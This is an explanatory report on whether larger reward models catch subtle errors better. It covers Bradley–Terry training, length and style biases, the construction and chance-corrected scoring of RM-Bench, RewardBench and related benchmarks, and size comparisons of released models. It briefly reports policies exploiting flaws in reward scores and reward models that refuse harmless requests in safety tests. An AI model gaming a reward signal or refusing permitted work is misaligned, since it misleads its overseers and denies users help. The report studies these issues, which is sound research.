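# How far scale alone improves reward models at detecting subtle errors

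## What reward models do and why small errors are hard for them

A reward model scores or compares answers to a prompt and is trained to rank the better answer first. Most reward models are themselves language models, adapted to output a number instead of text. Developers use these numbers to train other language models and to choose among their answers. *RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which presents a benchmark for reward models, attributes much of the success of systems such as ChatGPT and Claude to methods in which reward models play a central part.

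Reward models can easily rank a helpful answer above gibberish, but they have more trouble with subtle errors, which make an answer wrong while leaving it close to a correct one in wording, length and polish. Examples include a swapped technical term or a dropped minus sign halfway through a derivation. Reward models range from a few hundred million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to hundreds of billions, and the large ones cost far more to train and run. It therefore matters whether increasing size alone, with the same training data, objective and type of model, makes them better at catching such errors.

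The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first collect preference pairs, each a prompt with two answers, one labelled chosen (better) and one rejected (worse). The labels come from people, other language models or automatic checks. Developers train the reward model on these pairs. Then the policy, the language model they want to improve, writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm usually subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from the policy's starting point, which limits how much the policy can exploit flaws in the scores.

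Best-of-N selection needs no further training. The policy writes N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists data filtering as another use of reward models.

If a reward model gives a right answer and a subtly wrong one the same score, best-of-N selection picks between them at random. In RLHF, equal scores do not push the policy towards the right answer, and if the wrong answer scores higher, training reinforces the mistake.

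### From a base model to a score

Training starts from a base model, a language model that can already predict text. As it processes an answer, the network turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, the hidden state. Normally a last layer converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To build a scalar reward model, developers swap that layer for a linear score head:

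r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, h(x, y) the final hidden state at the answer's last token, w a list of weights learned in training, and b a constant. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h(x, y), plus b. For a wrong word in the middle of an answer to lower the score, h(x, y) must contain some trace of the error, and w must give that trace some weight.

The standard way to learn from preference pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into a probability. Write y⁺ for the chosen answer, y⁻ for the rejected one, and r⁺ and r⁻ for their scores. Then

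P(y⁺ is better than y⁻, given x) = σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Only the gap counts: adding ten points to every score changes nothing. The Bradley–Terry loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

and training lowers its average over all the pairs. The loss is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far higher, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and larger still when the rejected answer is ahead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, which is a fair summary of how simple it is.

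### The Schrödinger's cat example

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three answers about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct answer states that the cat illustrates quantum superposition (one system in several states at once). The first wrong answer changes only one word, replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which concerns linked particles. The second wrong answer keeps that error and adds a closing phrase about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics". URM-LLaMa-3-8B, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored the three answers 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66.

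| Correct answer (4.48) compared with | Score gap | Bradley–Terry probability that the correct answer is better | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same sentence, one wrong word (4.47) | 0.01 | 50.2% | 0.688 |
| Longer answer with the same error (4.66) | −0.18 | 45.5% | 0.787 |

In the first row, the model ranks the answers correctly, but by a margin so small that the order is effectively chance. In the second row, it ranks them in the wrong order, and best-of-N selection among the three answers would return the longer wrong one. Correcting the physics raised the score by only 0.01 points, while adding an empty phrase to the wrong version raised it by 0.19.

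This is a single example, chosen to illustrate a point. The percentages assume that the model's scores are on the scale the formula requires, and a model trained somewhat differently might spread its scores more or less widely. But the order of the three answers doesn't depend on that assumption.

### Why near-identical answers give a weak training signal

Training may not fix this kind of failure, even though the loss penalises it, because a single pair may move the parameters too little.

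The size of the step depends partly on the prediction error, 1 − σ(r⁺ − r⁻). This is near zero when the model confidently ranks the pair correctly, one half when the scores are equal, and close to one when the model is confidently wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this a form of implicit hard-example mining, because training concentrates on the pairs that the model has not yet separated. On this account, the cat pair should be useful for training, since its prediction error is 0.4975.

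Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, found a second factor that works against it. For the score head the step has the size

(1 − σ(r⁺ − r⁻)) × ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the two final hidden states and the double bars denote the distance between them. The reason is simple: the score is a weighted sum of the hidden state, so where the two hidden states agree, raising one score raises the other equally and the effects cancel. For the rest of the network Xie and colleagues derive an upper bound of the same form, under a smoothness assumption.

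Suppose, with invented numbers, that two sentences differing by one word have hidden states one unit apart, while a polite refusal and a bomb recipe have hidden states ten units apart. Suppose also that the model has learned to score the refusal two points higher than the recipe, so it gives the wrong ranking a probability of 0.12, but is still guessing on the one-word pair, where that probability is 0.50. The refusal pair then moves the score head by 0.12 × 10 = 1.2 and the one-word pair moves it by 0.50 × 1 = 0.5, so the pair the model has mostly mastered has more than twice the effect.

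An upper bound doesn't prove that this happens in practice, but measurements by Xie and colleagues support it. They grouped pairs with nearly the same prediction error and found that within each group the steps grew with the distance between hidden states. Across the categories of RewardBench, an older benchmark, reasoning pairs had the closest hidden states and produced the smallest steps. In these pairs, a single logical error often separates the right answer from the wrong one.

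They then divided each pair's loss by its distance, relative to a running average, and retrained two small models on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. Accuracy on reasoning pairs rose by between 3 and 8 percentage points in all four combinations, which is decent evidence that the weak signal hurts accuracy. But the weak signal explains only part of the problem. On RM-Bench, where the errors are subtler and chance is 50%, overall accuracy rose only from 57.9% to 59.0% in the one comparison they ran.

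The labels can also be a problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that when two answers are too similar, labels may become noisy and expensive. A hurried rater who misses the word "entanglement" labels the pair at random, and half the time the resulting small update trains the model to prefer the wrong answer.

### Why length is easier to learn than truth

Another disadvantage of the cat pair is that the model can learn only something narrow from it: in this context, "superposition" deserves a higher score than "entanglement". Few other pairs in the training set would lead to the same adjustment. Length differs in almost every pair, whatever the topic, so if longer answers win more often than they lose, thousands of small updates add up to higher scores for longer answers.

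Longer answers win more often in preference data. In 2023 Singhal, Xu and colleagues, in *A Long Way to Go*, checked how well the rule "always pick the longer answer" matched the labels in three preference datasets, and got 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1%. This modest advantage had a large effect on the reward models they trained from a 7-billion-parameter base. They tracked each training pair over several passes through the data and found that most pairs stayed near zero confidence. The pairs that the models ranked confidently and correctly were mostly ones where the longer answer was better, while the confident mistakes were overwhelmingly on pairs where the shorter answer was better. On the dataset with the 55.7% figure, the ordinary reward model reached 61.5% accuracy. Balancing the pairs by length lowered this to 52.6%, barely above chance, though it also left less training data.

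*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, early in training, an idealised network learns a misleading feature faster than the true one if the misleading feature is both frequent and strong. The proof doesn't cover real reward models, but the result fits what Singhal and colleagues saw.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often rate thorough answers higher, and that thorough answers tend to be longer. A reward model that ignored length entirely might therefore predict human preferences less well. Length becomes misleading when the longer answer is the less correct one, as in the cat example.

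Other shortcuts besides length include formatting, template phrases and markers of confidence (*DynaCF*, 2026). *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examines how reward models pick up such cues from a slight tilt in their training data and come to rely on them more than people do. In a sample of a widely used training set, when only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. When the researchers rewrote answers to add jargon and changed little else, reward models trained on that data disagreed with the majority of human raters in more than half of the cases. Averaged over five cues, the correlation between the cue and a strong reward model's judgments was +0.36, compared with −0.12 for human judgments.

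### Three things called scale

When reward models are said to "improve with scale", "scale" can mean parameters, training data or inference compute. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* gives a range of 350 million to 70 billion parameters and reports that larger reward models tend to generalise better, though this claim covers answers of all kinds, not just those with subtle errors. Training data here means preference pairs, which numbered from about 20,000 to 100,000 in the datasets that Singhal and colleagues used. Inference compute is the computation spent on each judgment, for example on longer reasoning or repeated votes.

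This report is about the effect of parameter count, which is easier to isolate in scalar reward models. They process each answer in a single forward pass, so they can't reason for longer, as generative reward models can by writing their verdicts as text. This doesn't fully separate the effect of parameters from that of extra computation, since a larger network also does more arithmetic per pass.

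There is good reason to expect more parameters to help, because larger networks store more knowledge. A model can't score "superposition" above "entanglement" for the right reason unless it has stored the difference between them. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models with 1 to 405 billion parameters for scholarly references on 24 topics, then checked whether the references were real. Recall quality rose with the number of parameters and with the amount of literature on the topic. Together, these two factors explained 60% of the variation across models and topics, and 74% to 94% within a single model family. In three of the four families, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of 0.22 to 0.24 on a quality scale from 0 to 1.

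If reward models inherit this pattern, size should help most with errors about obscure things. Schrödinger's cat is well known, and an 8-billion-parameter model has very probably learned the relevant fact, so ignorance is a less likely explanation for the near-tie in its scores. A larger base model might also place near-identical answers further apart in its hidden states, which would strengthen the training signal. Xie and colleagues didn't test this, as their models had only about 2 and 3 billion parameters.

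Scale alone may not be enough, because a reward model can encode a fact without having been trained to reward answers that get it right. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on how far the chosen answer outscores the rejected one, not on whether the higher score reflects accuracy.

Even ordinary language models don't always behave as reliably as their stored knowledge would allow. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual reliability, found that accuracy rises clearly with size but that larger models don't consistently hallucinate less. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised factual recall by about 15 percentage points, even in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Presumably, much of that knowledge was already in the network, but the models could recall it only after training.

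Research on hidden states supports a similar point, but the evidence is more disputed. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) fitted a simple linear classifier to the hidden states of an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model and told correct from incorrect mathematical reasoning about 80% of the time. A score head is also linear, so in principle it could use the same information. But such a classifier may partly be detecting which problems are hard, which doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same problem. *Inside-Out* (2025) considers a version of this problem and trains its classifier mainly on questions that the model can mostly answer. According to the summary in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), it found that a model can rank the correct answer highest internally and still systematically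 fail to output it. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) answers the question in its title with "Mostly Not", so it is still unsettled how common such hidden knowledge is.

How much scale helps depends on why reward models miss subtle errors. If the base model lacks the relevant knowledge, more parameters should raise accuracy even when the preference pairs stay the same. If the base model has the knowledge but the pairs rarely rewarded using it, a larger model trained on those pairs may learn the same shortcuts, and better pairs would improve accuracy more than a larger model would.

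## How tests of subtle errors are built and scored against chance

To test whether larger reward models catch more errors, researchers need pairs of answers that differ in little besides the error. Otherwise a model can score well by detecting some other difference. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models. Its mathematics pairs have this weakness because people wrote the correct solutions and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a reward model can pass by recognising human writing, without doing any mathematics.

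FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, a scalar reward model built on the language model Llama 3, scored 86.4% on RewardBench's reasoning section, which is half mathematics and half code. RM-Bench uses similar problems but takes both answers in each pair from one model. When the two answers had the same style, FsfairX scored 65.3% in mathematics and 54.1% in code on RM-Bench. Chance is 50% on both tests. Familiarity may explain part of the gap, since Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) point out in *JudgeBench* that developers often train reward models on the dataset behind RewardBench's mathematics pairs.

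### How RM-Bench produces a wrong answer

GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, writes both the right and wrong answers in most of RM-Bench. Liu and colleagues' method for getting the wrong answers depends on the domain.

For chat, they added errors to GPT-4o's own answers. They took the prompts from an older chat test, removed 286 that didn't depend on facts about the world, and had GPT-4o answer the other 519. They then showed GPT-4o 23 worked examples of how to corrupt a sentence and asked it to do the same to its answers. In one example, a sentence about the two cruciate ligaments of the knee becomes a sentence about three, with an invented "middle" one. Human annotators checked that the original answer was correct and that the altered one contained the error. Prompts that failed either check were dropped, which removed about two thirds of them.

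For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled several GPT-4o answers to each problem, sorted them using known solutions or unit tests (small programs that check whether code gives the right output), and kept one right and one wrong answer, so the errors are GPT-4o's own. One coding problem asks for a function that rounds to the nearest integer, with halves going away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15. The wrong answer uses Python's built-in rounding function and includes the false claim that it rounds halves this way, when Python actually rounds 14.5 to 14. A mathematics problem asks for which x tan(arccos(x²)) is defined. The only point to exclude is x = 0, because arccos(0) = π/2. The wrong answer includes the fact that arccos(0) = π/2 but excludes x² = 1 instead.

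The fourth domain, safety, differs from the others because the wrong answer either refuses a harmless request, such as one about how to bomb an enemy base in a video game, or complies with a harmful one. An uncensored model wrote the wrong answers to the harmful requests, so those pairs don't follow the same-model rule. Few people would call these errors subtle, yet safety makes up a quarter of the overall score.

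The researchers then produced each answer in three styles. The first is GPT-4o's usual style, which tends to be long and formatted in Markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text). For the second, GPT-4o removed the formatting and kept the content. For the third, it summarised the plain version. In chat, the summaries average 40 tokens and the formatted answers more than 400. In code, the difference is much smaller, with roughly 500 tokens for the summaries and 660 for the formatted answers, because the program itself takes up most of the answer.

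### From nine comparisons to three scores

Three versions of the right answer and three of the wrong one give nine comparisons per prompt. Liu and colleagues arrange them in a 3×3 matrix and average its cells in groups of three:

| Style of the correct answer | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed, with Markdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
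| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed, with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Easy accuracy is measured on comparisons in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style, Hard accuracy on those in which the wrong answer does, and Normal accuracy on those in which the styles match. In chat, however, the detailed wrong answers are about 16% longer than the detailed right ones, so length slightly favours the wrong answer in two of the three Normal cells. The design also controls only for length and Markdown, not for other biases such as the strong preference for code without explanation that Liu and colleagues noticed in one reward model.

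FsfairX scored 86.5% on Easy, 71.3% on Normal and 43.3% on Hard. The mean of the three is 67.0%, its overall score.

To see how far such figures lie from guessing, suppose that a model recognises the right answer in a share k of the pairs and guesses on the rest, with a probability c of guessing right. Its accuracy a is then k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives

k = (a − c) / (1 − c)

The result is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect score. With c = 0.5, FsfairX's Normal accuracy of 71.3% on same-style pairs becomes 0.43. This figure is better read as a distance from chance than as a sign that the model recognises the better answer in 43% of pairs and guesses on the other 57%, because scalar reward models compute a score for every answer in the same way.

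The last two columns below leave out safety and average the other three domains:

| FsfairX on RM-Bench | Accuracy | Corrected for chance | Accuracy without safety | Corrected for chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 86.5% | 0.73 | 82.9% | 0.66 |
| Normal | 71.3% | 0.43 | 63.8% | 0.28 |
| Hard | 43.3% | −0.13 | 32.6% | −0.35 |
| Average | 67.0% | 0.34 | 59.8% | 0.20 |

FsfairX's overall score of 67% overstates how well it detects subtle errors. On the pairs with subtle errors, its score is a fifth of the way from chance to perfect.

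### What a score below 50% means

A model that can't detect an error and has no other reason to prefer either answer will be right about half the time. To score well below 50%, it must use information that separates right answers from wrong ones, but favor the wrong ones. FsfairX scored 18.6% on the Hard comparisons in chat, so reversing its choices there would give a score of 81.4%.

Malik and colleagues produced this kind of failure on purpose by training some reward models on preference data with the labels flipped. One of these models learned a good deal about quality but rewarded the worse answers, so it scored 6.1% on RewardBench 2, where picking one of four answers at random gives 25% on most of the questions.

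In RM-Bench, the misleading information is style. A model that always chose the more elaborate answer would get 100% on Easy, about 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard. FsfairX got 72.1% on the Normal chat comparisons, so it doesn't choose on style alone. It often detects the error, but its preference for long, formatted text then outweighs that signal.

A larger model may score higher on Hard because it detects more errors or because style sways it less. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model that Liu and colleagues used as a reward model, got 69.4% on Hard and only 57.5% on Easy, which suggests a bias in the other direction, toward short answers. Its Hard score is 26 points above that of FsfairX, but on Normal, where style is held equal, it got 67.6%, nearly four points below FsfairX. Normal accuracy is therefore the cleaner measure of whether a model can detect subtle errors, and the gap between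 Easy and Hard measures how much style sways it.

Ties are a minor complication. The scoring code that Liu and colleagues released counts a comparison as correct only if the right answer scores strictly higher, so a model that gave every answer the same score would get 0%, not 50%. Scalar reward models rarely produce exact ties, but a language model asked for a mark out of ten produces them frequently.

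### How much of a score is luck

If each of n prompts gives one independent right-or-wrong result, and the true accuracy is p, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

and about 95% of measurements fall within two standard errors of the true value. Near 50%, this comes to 4.4 percentage points for 129 prompts and 3.3 points for 228. The 95% margins are then about ±8.6 and ±6.5 points.

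Those two sample sizes are the chat and code counts in the RM-Bench paper's summary of its data, but the chat count needs correcting. The paper's text puts it at 183 rather than 129, and the published chat scores are based on 183 prompts, for which the margin is ±7.2 points. Easy, Normal and Hard accuracy each cover three comparisons per prompt, so every chat score must be a multiple of 1/549 with 183 prompts, or of 1/387 with 129. FsfairX's Hard score of 18.58% is 102/549, and no multiple of 1/387 rounds to it. The scores that Liu and colleagues later released for DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before answering, fit 129 prompts instead, since its Hard chat score of 72.61% is 281/387. Apparently Liu and colleagues cut the chat set after running their main experiments, so older and newer chat scores may not cover the same questions.

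The paper also reports 529 mathematics pairs built from 447 problems, so either some problems supplied more than one pair or the 447 is an error.

The nine comparisons for each prompt aren't independent, because they share a prompt and an error. A model that lacks information about superposition, for example, will probably fail several of them at once. Treating all 1,161 comparisons from the 129 prompts as independent would give a standard error of 1.5 points. If the nine results for each prompt always agreed, the standard error would stay at 4.4 points. The actual value is between these two and depends on how strongly the nine results are correlated.

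Whether FsfairX's Normal accuracy of 54.1% on code shows any ability to detect errors depends on how independent the three cells are. The margin is ±3.7 points if they are independent, which narrowly excludes the 50% expected by chance, and ±6.5 points if they always agree, which includes it. Even the wider margin is probably too narrow, because some prompts share a problem. Liu and colleagues started from 984 coding prompts, made up of 164 problems in six programming languages each, so at least 64 of the 228 prompts they kept must repeat a problem already in the set.

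The low Hard scores are much less likely to be due to sampling noise. Even if all three Hard cells always agreed, FsfairX's 43.3% across the four domains would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, so it would still be about five standard errors below chance.

Comparing two reward models on the same prompts is a little easier, because prompts that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the gap between their scores. Suppose two models of different sizes are equally good and disagree on 20% of 129 prompts. The gap then has a standard error of √(0.20/129), or 3.9 percentage points, so the larger model could come out seven points ahead by chance.

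### What other tests count as a subtle error

The Chat Hard section of RewardBench mostly tests instruction following, so it is less like RM-Bench than its name suggests. Of its 456 pairs, 419 come from LLMBar, which *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced to test whether a language model acting as evaluator can tell which of two outputs follows the instruction. In the largest group of pairs, the wrong answer is a good reply to a similar but different prompt. The remaining 37 pairs come from another chat test and set answers rated 7 or 8 out of 10 against answers rated 5 or 6. A reward model can do well on most of Chat Hard by checking that the reply fits the request, without knowing whether the reply is true.

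Two other tests are closer to RM-Bench's mathematics and code domains. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built PPE Correctness from five existing benchmarks with checkable answers. They had four language models each answer every prompt 32 times, then drew five pairs of one right and one wrong answer from each model's answers to a prompt. JudgeBench, by Tan and colleagues, applies the same idea to harder questions, using answers from GPT-4o. It keeps only questions that GPT-4o sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, on the theory that a model that can't reliably solve a problem will also struggle to tell its correct solutions from its incorrect ones.

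| Test | Size | What is wrong with the wrong answer | Check on the labels | Chance level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RM-Bench | About 1,300 prompts, nine comparisons each | An injected false fact, a model's own mistake, or a misplaced refusal or compliance | Annotators in chat; known answers and unit tests in mathematics and code | 50% |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 456 pairs | Usually a fluent reply to a different instruction | People | 50% |
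| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts | Depends on the subset | Depends on the subset | 25%, except for Ties |
| PPE Correctness | 2,555 prompts, five pairs each | A model's own mistake | Automatic checks | 50% |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs | A model's own mistake on a hard question | Automatic checks and a second language model | 50% for reward models, lower for many judges |

Mistakes that nobody planted resemble those a reward model has to judge in use, but their style isn't controlled. Frick and colleagues include a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably ranks answers only by length, with longer ones first. It scored between 48% and 52% on four of the five benchmarks and 31% on code. If few answers tie in length, preferring the shorter answer would score about 69% on code, higher than all but one of the 15 reward models and language-model judges in their comparison. Answers with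 wrong programs therefore evidently tend to be longer in that set, so a preference for brevity can look like skill at finding bugs.

RewardBench 2 offers four answers, one of which is right. Malik and colleagues chose this format to widen the gap between guessing and a perfect score. Picking at random gives 25% accuracy. This is higher than the 12.5% chance of winning three independent coin flips because the three comparisons share the right answer, so a high score for that answer wins all three. The correction uses c = 0.25, so 40% accuracy becomes 0.20, the same as 60% on a test with two answers.

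Five of the six subsets work this way:

- Factuality (475 prompts) has false statements, some of them natural and some from a model under instruction to make subtle factual errors.
- Precise Instruction Following (160) has answers that break a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter u.
- Math (183) has wrong solutions to questions that people really asked.
- Safety (450) concerns when to comply and when to refuse.
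- Focus (495) has off-topic answers, made by the LLMBar method of slightly rewriting the prompt.

Factuality and Math come closest to testing for subtle errors like the one in the Schrödinger's cat example. They are two of the six equally weighted parts of the final score, so a rise in the average may come mostly from the other four.

The sixth subset, Ties (102 prompts), has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Its score combines two conditions. Every right answer must score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the right ones. The second condition penalises a model that strongly prefers red to green for no reason. Random guessing rarely meets the first condition. If a question had seven right answers and three wrong ones, for example, a random ordering would put all seven right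 answers on top once in 120 tries. If guessing scores zero on Ties, the chance level for the whole benchmark is about 21% instead of 25%.

### Why asking twice lowers the chance level

A language model that compares two answers side by side often favours the first or the second because of its position. JudgeBench therefore shows such judges each pair twice, with the order swapped. Tan and colleagues count the result as correct if the judge picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. Contradictory picks or two ties count as wrong.

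The chance level depends on how a judge chooses when it can't identify the better answer. A judge that flips a coin each time has a 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, chance of being right both times. One that picks at random among the first answer, the second and a tie scores one in three. A judge that always picks the answer shown first scores 0%. A judge that picks by an irrelevant but stable feature, such as which answer has more commas, is consistent on every pair and scores about 50%.

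Tan and colleagues nevertheless use 50% as the random baseline throughout, and conclude that GPT-4o with a simple prompt, at 50.9%, does no better than guessing. That seems too harsh, because GPT-4o's score is 0.35 when corrected against a coin-flipping judge.

Scalar reward models score each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect them and their chance level is 50%. The same score can therefore mean different things for a reward model and a language model judge. On JudgeBench, the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as a judge, both scored 64.3%. Corrected for chance, the reward model's score is 0.29, while Claude's is between 0.29, if its guesses were stable, and 0.52, if they were random.

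Low scores are also harder to interpret here. PandaLM, a small judge trained for the task, got 13.1%. On RM-Bench, a score that low would suggest a systematic preference for wrong answers, but here it may mean only that PandaLM changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed.

### How wrong labels cap the score

If a share e of the labels is wrong, a reward model that makes no mistakes will disagree with them and score 1 − e. For a model with true accuracy a, and mislabelled pairs that are no harder or easier than the others, the measured accuracy on a two-answer test is

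a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The second term accounts for wrong verdicts on wrongly labelled pairs, which count as correct. Wrong labels leave chance accuracy at 50% but multiply each model's distance from chance, and the gap between any two models, by 1 − 2e. With 5% wrong labels, a perfect model scores 95%, and a true gap of 10 points between a small and a large model shrinks to 9.

Label errors are a far bigger problem in older preference data. According to Lambert and colleagues, disagreement between annotators limits accuracy on some of these datasets to between 60% and 70%. If a ceiling of 65% means that 35% of the labels are wrong, a true accuracy gap of 10 points between two models would show up as 3. Such a test could easily hide a benefit from size, which is a good reason to prefer test sets with checkable answers.

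Automatic checks of answers can also be wrong. Unit tests can miss a bug, and a model can reach the right final answer through faulty reasoning, or even nonsense if the question is multiple-choice. To limit such false passes, Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% of the answers were correct. A checker can also reject a correct answer because of its format. Tan and colleagues had a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, check every solution and discarded those on which it disagreed with the automatic check. When they looked at the disagreements, they found that format was the cause.

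Malik and colleagues checked the labels in RewardBench 2 more thoroughly for some subsets than for others. They checked every Math item by hand, because they found even the best language models unreliable as graders, but only half of the Safety items. For Focus, they checked the method rather than each item. For Factuality, GPT-4o labelled the answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate of each four, and the researchers threw out the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. This probably removed many bad labels, but it may also have removed many of the subtlest errors, because two good judges are likely to differ on those. If both models accepted the same false answer as correct, that item is still in the set, and a larger reward model that correctly rejects the answer will lose points.

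The Hard pairs in RM-Bench often set a correct answer of 40 tokens against one of 400 or more that contains a mistake along with a lot of accurate and useful detail. Liu and colleagues label the short answer as better. Tan and colleagues defend the general principle behind this label, that correctness should come before style. But some people would prefer the longer answer, and fact-checking can't settle which answer is better overall. A reward model trained on those people's choices would score below chance on these pairs even if it had learned their preferences accurately.

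## Comparisons of released reward models of different sizes

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested 36 reward models with 2 billion to 340 billion parameters on RM-Bench, and the largest came third. That model, NVIDIA's Nemotron-340B-Reward, averaged 69.5%. Skywork AI's Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B averaged 70.1% with less than a fortieth of the parameters. Two 70-billion-parameter models from the Allen Institute for AI's Tulu series reached only about 63%.

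| Reward model | Parameters | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Average | Average without safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 | 61.5 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 71.2 | 61.8 | 54.1 | 93.1 | 70.0 | 62.4 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 340 billion | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 69.5 | 63.5 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 20 billion | 63.1 | 66.8 | 56.7 | 86.5 | 68.3 | 62.2 |
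| Tulu 2.5, preference mix | 70 billion | 58.2 | 51.4 | 55.5 | 87.1 | 63.0 | 55.0 |
| Tulu 2.5, UltraFeedback | 70 billion | 59.7 | 56.9 | 53.4 | 81.3 | 62.8 | 56.6 |

Skywork's lead over Nemotron comes entirely from the safety category, and mostly from the half that tests harmless requests that sound alarming. On those, Skywork preferred the helpful answer to the refusal 93.1% of the time and Nemotron 77.6%, while the two models are nearly level on harmful requests. This difference has little to do with detecting subtle errors, and without the safety category Nemotron has the highest average of all 36 models, though only by about a point.

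A one-point difference between two released models' scores means very little. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained the same 9-billion-parameter reward model five times, changing only the random seed, and the standard deviation of its overall RM-Bench score was 0.7 points. Developers usually release one training run, so a released model's score depends on chance in training as well as in the choice of test questions.

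The much-quoted figure of 46.6% comes from the same 2024 results. The RM-Bench abstract gives it as the "average performance" of state-of-the-art models under style interference, but it is the Hard accuracy of one model, Skywork's 8B, whose average is 70.1%. Seven of the top 20 models scored above 50% on Hard, including Nemotron with 56.1%.

### Separating error detection from style

Nemotron beats Skywork's 8B model by 9.5 points on Hard, but it does worse on Easy (81.0% against 89.0%) and on Normal (71.4% against 74.7%). Its lead on Hard may therefore come from a weaker style bias rather than from better error detection.

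A rough calculation can separate the two effects. It is this reference's own, and uses only the accuracies that Liu and colleagues published. Suppose that the right answer's lead over the wrong one is the sum of three parts: an amount c for content, an amount s for style, and random variation between pairs that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Style helps the right answer on Easy pairs and hurts it on Hard pairs, so

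Easy accuracy = Φ(c + s)

Hard accuracy = Φ(c − s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Running Φ backwards turns each accuracy into a z-score, which is 0 for 50%, positive above that and negative below it. Then

c = (z_Easy + z_Hard) / 2

s = (z_Easy − z_Hard) / 2

Nemotron's z-scores are 0.88 and 0.15, which gives c = 0.52 and s = 0.36. Skywork's are 1.23 and −0.09, which gives c = 0.57 and s = 0.66. The two models are about equally good at telling right content from wrong, but style affects the smaller model nearly twice as much. With Skywork's s, Nemotron's Hard accuracy would be Φ(0.52 − 0.66), or about 44%, slightly below Skywork's. So the 340B model's advantage on Hard pairs comes from less style bias, not better error detection.

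The calculation assumes that style helps on Easy pairs exactly as much as it hurts on Hard ones, that all pairs are equally difficult, and that random variation is the same everywhere. None of these assumptions is quite true. For example, safety pairs are much easier than code pairs, and averaging their accuracies before taking z-scores distorts the result. The formula also predicts that Normal accuracy should be Φ(c), which is 69.7% for Nemotron and 71.6% for Skywork. These predictions are 1.7 and 3.1 points too low, but they correctly rank Skywork above Nemotron.

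*Patterning in Practice* offers a better check, because Wang, Donoway and Murfet deliberately changed a model's style bias while keeping its size fixed. They estimated how each of 74,508 training pairs affected the model's losses on Easy, Normal and Hard pairs, then reweighted the training pairs to make the model worse on Easy and better on Hard, and retrained it. Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, a bigger gain than the gap between Skywork and Nemotron. Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and Normal accuracy fell from 70.6% to 69.1%.

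Most of that change correctly appears in s, which falls from 0.67 to 0.23. But c also falls, from 0.48 to 0.40, although Normal accuracy barely moved. Differences in c of less than about 0.1 are therefore too small to interpret, including the 0.05 difference between Nemotron and Skywork.

The tie is even clearer without safety. Nemotron then has the higher c (0.34 against 0.29), but Skywork still has the higher Normal accuracy (67.6% against 65.4%). So the small model isn't clearly better at finding errors, but the comparison shows no sign of the large improvement one might hope for from 42 times as many parameters.

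Code is a possible exception. Nemotron has the highest code average of the 36 models, at 59.4%, and leads Skywork on code even for Normal pairs, by 60.5% to 56.9%. With only 228 code prompts, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

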